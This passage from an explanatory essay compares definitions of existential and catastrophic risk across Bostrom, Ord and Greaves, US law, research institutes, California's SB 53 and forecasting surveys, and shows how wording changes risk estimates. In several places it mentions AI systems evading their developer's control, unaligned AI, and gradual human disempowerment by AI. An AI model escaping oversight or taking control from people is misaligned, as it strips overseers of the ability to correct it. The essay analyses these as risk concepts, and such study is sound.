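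An expected-value definition can't be applied without deciding how to value different futures. The contented world would contain about 8 × 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. This is eight times Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the lives that extinction would prevent, because he assumed a population of only 1 billion. Someone who cares about future generations on Earth could therefore make preventing extinction a very high priority and still be delighted with the contented world. But if people might otherwise have settled other planets, and value grows with the number of happy lives, the contented world achieves less than a millionth of a billionth of the possible value. People who value these futures differently would mean different things by "the probability of existential catastrophe", so comparing their estimates would be misleading.

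We could instead count only the futures that almost everyone would reject, which would include the cruel regime but not the contented world. But almost everyone might be wrong. Bostrom imagines a genie who offers humanity any future it likes, and points out that we might all agree on one that turned out to be dismal. Ord worries about "desired dystopias", in which ideology or manipulation has corrupted people's choices, such as a world that completely renounces technological progress. Elsewhere, though, he describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world "with little or no value", which hardly fits billions of free and happy people. A vote would not fully settle the matter either, because a permanent ban would bind everyone born over the next billion years, and none of them could vote on it.

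Part of the disagreement is about facts. Ord says that giving up further technology would "ensure our destruction at the hands of natural risks". Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing analysis showing that existing technology couldn't protect us if we put more resources into it. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the chance of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If the chance were 1 in 870,000 and people did nothing to reduce it, the contented world would last 870,000 years on average. That is almost three times as long as our species has existed, but less than a thousandth of the billion years the story assumes.

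## How do laws, institutes and public statements use the term?

Official definitions of existential risk are mostly narrower than Bostrom's. In US law, the term covers only human extinction, while research institutes usually also include the collapse of civilisation. The gravest category in California's 2025 law on advanced AI is "catastrophic risk", which starts at 51 deaths or serious injuries.

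### Existential risk in US law

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions are now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, defines existential risk as the possibility that something will happen which makes humans extinct. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

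A permanent world dictatorship is therefore not an existential risk in US law. But the Act also requires the government to assess global catastrophic risks, and a permanent dictatorship or a collapse without recovery would probably count as one, since either would significantly harm civilisation. Neither definition mentions permanence, so these outcomes fall in the same category as disasters that people recover from in a few years.

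Congress changed some of the wording late. Ten days before the Act became law, a Senate committee reported its own version of the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), in which global catastrophic risks included events that would "destroy" civilisation. It also defined "global catastrophic and existential threats" as those that could devastate civilisation worldwide or lead to extinction. The final definition of these threats mentions neither extinction nor global scale. It covers any threat that could cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", so a danger to one country's power grid might count. Congress probably didn't intend this, because it kept the same list of examples, including nuclear war, supervolcanoes and severe pandemics.

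The Act's threats can have any likelihood, and nothing in the definitions requires them to be hard to foresee.

RAND (2024), the research organisation that carried out the first assessment under the Act, found that researchers disagree even about what counts as "extinction". Some would use the word only if nobody were left, others once fewer than 5,000 people remained. People also disagree about whether humanity would survive if everyone lived underground, lost their free will to a manipulative force, or uploaded their minds to computers. RAND didn't settle these questions. It assessed effects on well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths.

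It also gave particular attention to the collapse of civilisation, which it treated as both a global catastrophe and a route to extinction. Survivors might be unable to deflect an asteroid, for example, or to control the nuclear materials and dangerous germs left behind. Elsewhere in its report, RAND describes existential risk as involving a permanent end of human potential. This is much closer to Bostrom's definition than to the Act's narrow one, so the wider idea still appears in the government's work.

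American officials don't always follow the legal definition either. RAND notes that Lloyd Austin, as Secretary of Defense, called climate change existential. In 2021 the National Intelligence Council, which advises the government on long-term trends, described existential risks as improbable events that are "difficult to forecast and expensive to prepare for". This description comes closer than the Act to treating unpredictability as part of the idea, although the Council wasn't setting a legal test.

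### Extinction or collapse

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) once described existential risk as a threat to the human species. Its *About us* page now gives the centre's aim as reducing "the risk of human extinction or civilizational collapse". Torres recommended almost exactly this phrase for the public in 2019.

CSER's phrase doesn't require the collapse to be permanent. If civilisation collapsed and people rebuilt it three centuries later, it would cover the disaster but Bostrom's definition would not. That may not matter much in a statement of aims, because a research centre can work to prevent a recoverable collapse without claiming that it would be existential.

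CSER researchers Sundaram and Mani (2025) wrote *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They make permanence explicit by defining existential risks as hazards that could cause human extinction or "the irreversible collapse of society worldwide". They use "global catastrophic risk" for less severe disasters from which people could recover.

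The UN office has also used a broader definition, quoted by RAND: events leading to "either human extinction or the irreversible end of development". If "development" includes technological progress, this would cover permanent stagnation. If it means only economic development in poor countries, as it often does at the UN, the definition is harder to apply to the whole world.

Sundaram and Mani quote a definition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, in which an existential risk could kill everyone, or kill large parts of the population and leave the survivors unable to rebuild society "to current standards of living". A catastrophe with mass deaths would therefore be existential if the survivors could rebuild only to the living standards of 1950. Bostrom instead compares the survivors' lives with the best that humanity could have achieved. The institute's definition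 also requires mass death, so it leaves out a tyranny that kills few people.

### How many deaths make a global catastrophe?

Researchers have proposed several thresholds for a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković suggested 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic damage. The Global Challenges Foundation set the threshold at a tenth of the world's population, now about 800 million people. Luke Kemp and colleagues later proposed a quarter, or about 2 billion people, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as the food supply.

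The choice of threshold affects which past events qualify. The influenza of 1918 killed 100 million people, or 5.4% of the world's population, by the highest estimate that Sundaram and Mani cite. That is ten times Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but only about half of the Foundation's. Counting deaths alone, COVID-19 falls below all three thresholds if it killed 7 million people, but passes the lowest if it killed 20 million, the upper estimate.

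Kemp's group chose a threshold of a quarter of the world's population to separate unprecedented catastrophes from those that people have already lived through, such as the Black Death. Sundaram and Mani say the Black Death killed more than half of the world's population, which would put it above that threshold, but their figure looks more like an estimate for Europe alone.

RAND also notes that cancer kills about 10 million people every year, and diseases of the heart and blood vessels more than 20 million, yet nobody using the threshold of 10 million deaths seems to count these as global catastrophes. RAND infers that the threshold is meant for new events that start suddenly. That would exclude slow processes such as climate change, which RAND wants to include. Deaths and dollars also don't measure damage to governments or to the quality of life, so RAND uses the threshold only alongside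 other measures.

Some definitions avoid numbers by comparing a disaster with people's ability to cope. According to Sundaram and Mani, Baum and Handoh define a global catastrophe as an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. Specialists in epidemics define global catastrophic biological risks as those that could cause disasters that governments and companies could not control. Sundaram and Mani think this is more precise than a percentage, but object that the definition also requires the disaster to be sudden. Some of their colleagues have studied whether a chronic disease that spreads from person to person could qualify.

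Existential risk has no comparable threshold because the number of deaths doesn't determine whether humanity recovers, as Parfit's 99% war and the permanent tyranny illustrate. Researchers also have no past existential catastrophes to check a threshold against, whereas they can check one for global catastrophes against past epidemics and wars.

If existential risk means only extinction, the threshold is the death of everyone. Using a cutoff of 5,000 survivors instead makes it easier to say whether extinction has happened, but it can give the wrong answer, because a group of 4,000 people that doubled every fifty years would pass 8 billion in about 1,050 years. Greaves's α is also a threshold, but it measures a share of the future's value, which nobody can count the way they can count deaths.

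### "Extinction" in public statements

The best-known public statement on the subject uses the word "extinction" rather than "existential". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence declaration that the world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it should with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to society as a whole. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

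"Extinction" is useful here because readers know what it means and people can sign without agreeing on what humanity's potential is. Brevity also helped, since a longer text would have given potential signatories more to object to. According to the preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks, and the short statement was meant to make this easier.

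The word "extinction" leaves out futures in which people survive without any control over their lives. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, lists "disempowerment" among the immediate risks, with misinformation and malicious use, and treats the threat to human existence as a further danger. Kulveit and colleagues, by contrast, would count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

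The sentence gives extinction from AI a similar *priority* to pandemics and nuclear war, without comparing the size of these risks or saying that all three could end humanity. Some people read it differently. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the statement, later explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction".

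Other writers replaced "extinction" with "existential" when discussing the statement. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, wrote in the *New York Times* that AI might one day pose an "existential threat to humanity". The computer scientist Andrew Ng used the title *Existential Risk?* for a letter responding to the statement. Treating the two terms as equivalent does little harm when discussing a statement about extinction, but it is more misleading when discussing an estimate of the wider risk, such as Ord's one in six.

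In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes this demand, which contains neither "extinction" nor "existential". Extinction appears only in the introduction, at the end of a list of concerns that also includes disempowerment and the loss of freedom and dignity. Someone could therefore support the ban because they feared permanent tyranny, without believing AI might kill everyone.

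### Catastrophic risk in California's AI law

California's SB 53 regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An earlier Assembly analysis shows that legislators first considered a threshold of more than 100 people.

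The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these behaviours beside the number of casualties, as though any of them would be enough. Under the Assembly's wording, however, losing control of a model is only a way for a catastrophe to happen, so the risk that a model will escape and harm nobody would not qualify.

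This threshold of 50 people is far below those for global catastrophes. Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 10 million deaths is 200,000 times as high. The law has no higher category for threats to human survival, so a model that might kill everyone and a model that might injure 51 people both pose a "catastrophic risk". A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to make companies take precautions, since a state would want to prevent an attack that killed a hundred people even if it didn't threaten civilisation.

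Some much larger harms don't qualify. If a model caused 50 separate accidents that each killed 40 people, 2,000 people would die without any incident passing the threshold. The gradual damage that Kasirzadeh describes could be excluded for the same reason. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. Taken literally, this exclusion applies however many people might die.

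SB 53 also requires the risk to be foreseeable, which is nearly the opposite of making unpredictability part of the definition. The requirement is reasonable in a law, because a company can't prepare for a danger that nobody could have thought of. It can still cover dangers whose probability is very uncertain, since people can foresee that a model might help someone make a virus without knowing how likely this is. The proposed version of New York's RAISE Act that the Future of Privacy Forum compared with SB 53 set a stricter standard for liability, requiring the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. This would be harder to show for an unprecedented disaster.

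| Text and term | Severity | Scope | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code, existential risk | extinction | all humanity | no requirement |
| U.S. Code, global catastrophic risk | significant harm or setback to civilisation | global | no requirement |
| CSER, statement of aims | extinction or collapse | humanity or civilisation | no requirement |
| Sundaram and Mani, existential risk | extinction or irreversible collapse | worldwide | no requirement |
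| Center for AI Safety, risk of extinction | extinction | all humanity | no requirement |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | death, serious injury or property damage | more than 50 people or $1 billion | must be foreseeable |

In these texts, scope nearly always means the number of people or the area affected at the time. Only Sundaram and Mani explicitly extend it to later generations, with the word "irreversible", although extinction automatically affects those generations too.

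### Explaining the risk to the public

*Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) proposes a six-colour scale, from white to purple, for telling the public how serious a risk is. The scale is modelled on the Torino scale for asteroids and the Saffir–Simpson scale for hurricanes. Turchin and Denkenberger consider probabilities alone a poor way to communicate existential risks. They argue in a preprint that the figures are ambiguous and that a statement such as "a 10% chance that nuclear war will exterminate humanity" leaves out other things people need to know about the risk.

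The comparison with hurricanes could mislead people, because a higher hurricane category means a stronger storm, while Turchin and Denkenberger's colours depend mainly on the probability of human extinction in the next hundred years. A purple risk is more likely than a white one to cause extinction, but the outcome would be the same. Turchin and Denkenberger also allow adjustments for other aspects of severity and extend the scale to smaller catastrophes and the collapse of civilisation, so one colour may have to represent both the probability of a disaster and its severity.

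The colours also don't remove the need to estimate a probability. When the evidence is poor, giving a broad band is more honest than giving a precise figure, but experts disagree so widely about engineered diseases that they might still choose different colours.

There seems to be little direct research on what ordinary readers think "existential risk" means. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied how to communicate about a different term, "global catastrophic biological risks", in 2017 and 2018, according to PreventionWeb's *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases*. Sundaram and Mani provide some indirect evidence. They remark that "existential risk" is common in everyday language and often appears in publications unrelated to their field, such as those about existential risks to a particular industry. A reader who knows that usage would naturally take an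 existential risk to humanity to mean a risk of extinction.

Opinion polls often use words other than "existential risk", so they don't settle what the term means. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, and presented its statement about extinction as affirming this public concern. But a respondent could have been thinking of mass unemployment or a loss of freedom, without expecting anyone to die.

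## Which risks count under each definition?

Only one of the seven outcomes in the table below, an engineered pandemic that kills everyone, counts as existential under every definition. The rows are outcomes, not hazards, so a nuclear war could belong in either of the first two, depending on whether the survivors rebuild. "Most expected value" means more than half. The last column is about whether anyone can give the outcome a trustworthy probability today. Verdicts marked "facts" or "values" depend on a dispute about facts or values.

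| Outcome | Extinction only | Global and terminal (2002) | Pan-generational and crushing (2013) | Loss of most expected value | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war with recovery | no | no | no | no (facts) | yes |
| Collapse without recovery | no | yes | yes | yes (facts) | yes |
| Climate change that permanently lowers the number of people Earth can support | no | unclear (facts) | unclear (values) | unclear (facts and values) | partly (facts) |
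| Permanent world dictatorship | no | yes (values) | yes (values) | yes (values) | yes |
| Engineered pandemic that kills everyone | yes | yes | yes | yes (values) | yes |
| Replacement of humans by flourishing successors | unclear (values) | unclear (facts) | no (values) | no (values) | yes |
| Gradual loss of human control to AI | no | unclear (values) | unclear (values) | unclear (facts and values) | yes |

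### Why the verdicts differ

The pandemic's expected-value verdict depends on values only because it assumes that the future would have been good.

A nuclear war from which humanity recovers isn't extinction, and it isn't terminal or crushing for humanity as a whole because later generations live well. Whether it counts under the expected-value definition depends on what people could reasonably have expected when the war ended. Suppose the survivors had a one in four chance of rebuilding, and a future without rebuilding would have been worth nothing. The war then destroyed 75% of the future's expected value, so it counts even if they did rebuild.

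Collapse without recovery and permanent dictatorship both leave people alive, so an extinction-only definition excludes them. Both of Bostrom's charts include them because the harm is lasting ruin. On Torres's narrower reading, in which "terminal" means death, the entry in the 2002 column would be "no" for both. A collapse passes the expected-value test only if recovery was already unlikely when it happened. A dictatorship passes even with a small chance of escape, as in Greaves's example, but how much value it destroys is partly a moral question. If a regime banned politics but left everyone healthy and prosperous, people would disagree about whether that was a moderate loss or ruin.

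Climate change is harder to classify. Suppose it permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support from 8 billion to 2 billion, and those 2 billion live as well as people do now. On the 2002 chart, the classification depends on how the population shrinks. Mass starvation would be terminal for billions, but if couples had fewer children, nobody would suffer a severe harm. On the 2013 chart, a crushing harm means death or a much lower quality of life, and later generations would suffer neither. The outcome counts only if having fewer people than there could have been is itself a crushing harm.

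Greaves wants a definition to include this kind of case when it massively reduces total welfare. Her expected-value test can include it, but only for people who think that additional happy lives make the world better. On that view, the future has lost 75% of its value, which meets her 50% threshold but not a 90% one. Someone who cares only about how well people live would see no loss. Even someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might think the loss small if most of the future's expected value lies in settling other planets, because 2 billion people might still manage that.

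How much the planet would warm is also uncertain. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm it by 2.5 to 4°C, according to the assessment that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. But in one model, a common type of cloud breaks up at very high concentrations, which adds another 8°C. The table lists this outcome as partly unpredictable because scientists can forecast ordinary warming much better than the extremes.

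Successors could replace us violently or peacefully, perhaps through genetic enhancement. Either way, whether humans have gone extinct depends on whether "human" includes our descendants. Whether the replacement counts as an existential risk under the 2002 definition depends on whether the successors killed everyone, as in Torres's story of the copied extremist. Even if they did, the harm would not be pan-generational on the 2013 chart, because Bostrom counts such successors as part of humanity, and their later generations flourish.

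Greaves thinks that the replacement of humanity need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the successors are as intelligent and sentient as we are. Under the expected-value definition, such a replacement therefore doesn't count as an existential catastrophe for anyone who gives the successors' lives the same weight as ours, but it does for someone who cares specifically about human lives.

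A gradual loss of control to AI might leave people rich but powerless, as in the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe. On both charts, whether this counts as an existential risk depends on whether comfortable people who can no longer shape their future have suffered ruin. Under the expected-value test, the answer also depends on what the AI systems do. Little value might be lost if they kept running the economy in people's interests, but nearly all of it would be lost if they pursued worthless goals.

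Unpredictability doesn't help much in sorting these outcomes because almost all of them are unpredictable, including a war from which people recover and a future full of flourishing successors.

### Ord's estimates

The definition also affects probability estimates. The best known are Ord's in *The Precipice* (2020), which give the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His definition is broad, so the estimates include permanent collapse and dictatorship.

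| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war; climate change; other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Other natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
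| Total | 1 in 6 |

The separate figures add up to about 19%, slightly more than the total, but *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that they are meant to "show the right order of magnitude". Ord took unforeseen dangers seriously enough to give them a fifth of the total risk, but he attributed most of it to dangers people can already name.

These figures are now out of date. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and a better understanding of how the climate responds to them. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

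Specialists sometimes restate Ord's numbers as estimates of extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes the AI figure as a one in ten likelihood of extinction, and the consultancy Risk Frontiers includes it in a table of extinction risks in its report *Ranking of potential causes of human extinction*. But the figure also covers futures in which people survive without control over their destiny. Risk Frontiers explains that Ord began with a 50% chance that people develop AI smarter than humans this century. He combined this with a 20% chance that humanity would then fail to survive the transition with control over its destiny, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. The chance of extinction alone should therefore be lower.

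ÓhÉigeartaigh also compares Ord's total with a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risk, who put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. The two numbers are close, but the experts were estimating something narrower over a shorter period, so they were more pessimistic than Ord, perhaps by a lot.

### The forecasting tournament

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, forecast catastrophe and extinction separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, counts 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

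In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The choice of definition therefore changed the estimate by a factor of about three for experts and nine for superforecasters.

It also changed which danger came first. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates by cause:

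| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |

The superforecasters ranked the risks from AI and nuclear war differently depending on the outcome. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because funders worried that discussing pathogens could spread dangerous information.

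Some of the reasons people gave for low extinction figures concern only whether a few people would survive. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to peoples with no outside contact. Several teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down everyone in remote places. These are good reasons to think extinction is unlikely, but they are little help in estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe in the wider sense. If only a few isolated peoples survived, humanity might have lost nearly everything it could have achieved.

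Neither threshold covers every risk in the wider category. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would count as neither a catastrophe nor extinction, and a slow collapse could take longer than the five-year limit allows. But a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people would count as a catastrophe even if the survivors rebuilt.

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement between forecasters, since the experts and superforecasters answered the same questions. The experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views, despite rewards for persuasive arguments. The choice of participants may also have contributed to the disagreement. In the comments on the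 announcement, one reader notes that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

Results so far don't show which group to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views on long-term risk.

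### How much the wording matters

*Thousands of AI Authors*, the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers behind the range of 38% to 51% mentioned earlier, is a useful test because it put similar questions to different people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives these results for 2023:

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
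| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run effect of human-level AI, such as extinction | 5% | 9% |

In the third result, people asked about losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as people asked about AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. The same thing happened in the 2022 survey, with much smaller groups. Naming a specific cause may have made the danger easier to imagine. But the means differ less, and medians can jump when many people choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

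The survey report discusses the first three questions under a heading about human extinction, but none of them was about extinction alone. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of permanently taking control but would never kill everyone could have answered 10%, so it's impossible to separate extinction from permanent loss of control in these answers.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording. According to a comment on the tournament announcement, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they asked for percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the effect was probably smaller for the tournament's participants, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could exceed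 the difference between many published estimates.

In 2026, the audience at a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, and their mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists likely reasons why these figures were so much higher than the researchers'. The audience had chosen to attend and came from a different population, the question had changed, people picked a range instead of giving their own number, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. The result provides little evidence about what experts believe, and it shows the risk of comparing two percentages just because the questions look alike.

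For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another panel of experts in May and June 2026, asking about disasters of different sizes. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For an AI catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 5% if it progressed rapidly. For 2100, the medians were 2% and 10%. Experts could therefore call a serious AI disaster likely or unlikely, depending on how many deaths they had in mind. Neither threshold requires the harm to be permanent.

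### What to work on

If only extinction counts, the most useful measures are those that keep the last few thousand people alive, such as shelters with years of food or islands that can close their borders to a virus. A wide definition also gives people reason to help survivors rebuild, for example by protecting seeds, tools and technical knowledge.

The difference between extinction risk and existential risk could be large. The superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. If one in five nuclear catastrophes ended in extinction or permanent collapse, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.8%, about eleven times the extinction risk, and most of it would come from survivors failing to recover. If the fraction were one in forty, the existential risk would be 0.1%, which is Ord's estimate. On a wide definition, this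 fraction matters more than whether a few remote communities would survive, but the tournament's questions don't provide it.

Under a wide definition, limits on surveillance and on the concentration of power could also reduce existential risk directly, by making a permanent world dictatorship less likely. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be far from such a dictatorship, but it could make one easier to establish. Under an extinction-only definition, such as the one in US law, it would add to existential risk only if it made extinction more likely.

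The priorities still overlap. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues that a civilisation that avoids or copes with lesser catastrophes will have more resources, foresight and ability to cooperate when it faces a threat of extinction. Someone who cares only about extinction therefore has some reason to prevent a nuclear war that would leave survivors, since it could destroy, say, the ability to deflect an asteroid. Someone with a wide definition has the further reason that the survivors might never rebuild.

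Funding priorities also depend on more than probability. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but both they and the experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk. When they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters gave nuclear war the largest share in their final answers. Hadshar suggests they may have thought work on AI risk was underfunded at the time.

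Sometimes the definition determines whether a measure is worth taking. Suppose worldwide surveillance would reduce the chance of an engineered pandemic killing everyone by one percentage point, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by two. Someone trying only to prevent extinction would favour the surveillance, while someone who thought the dictatorship about as bad as extinction would oppose it.
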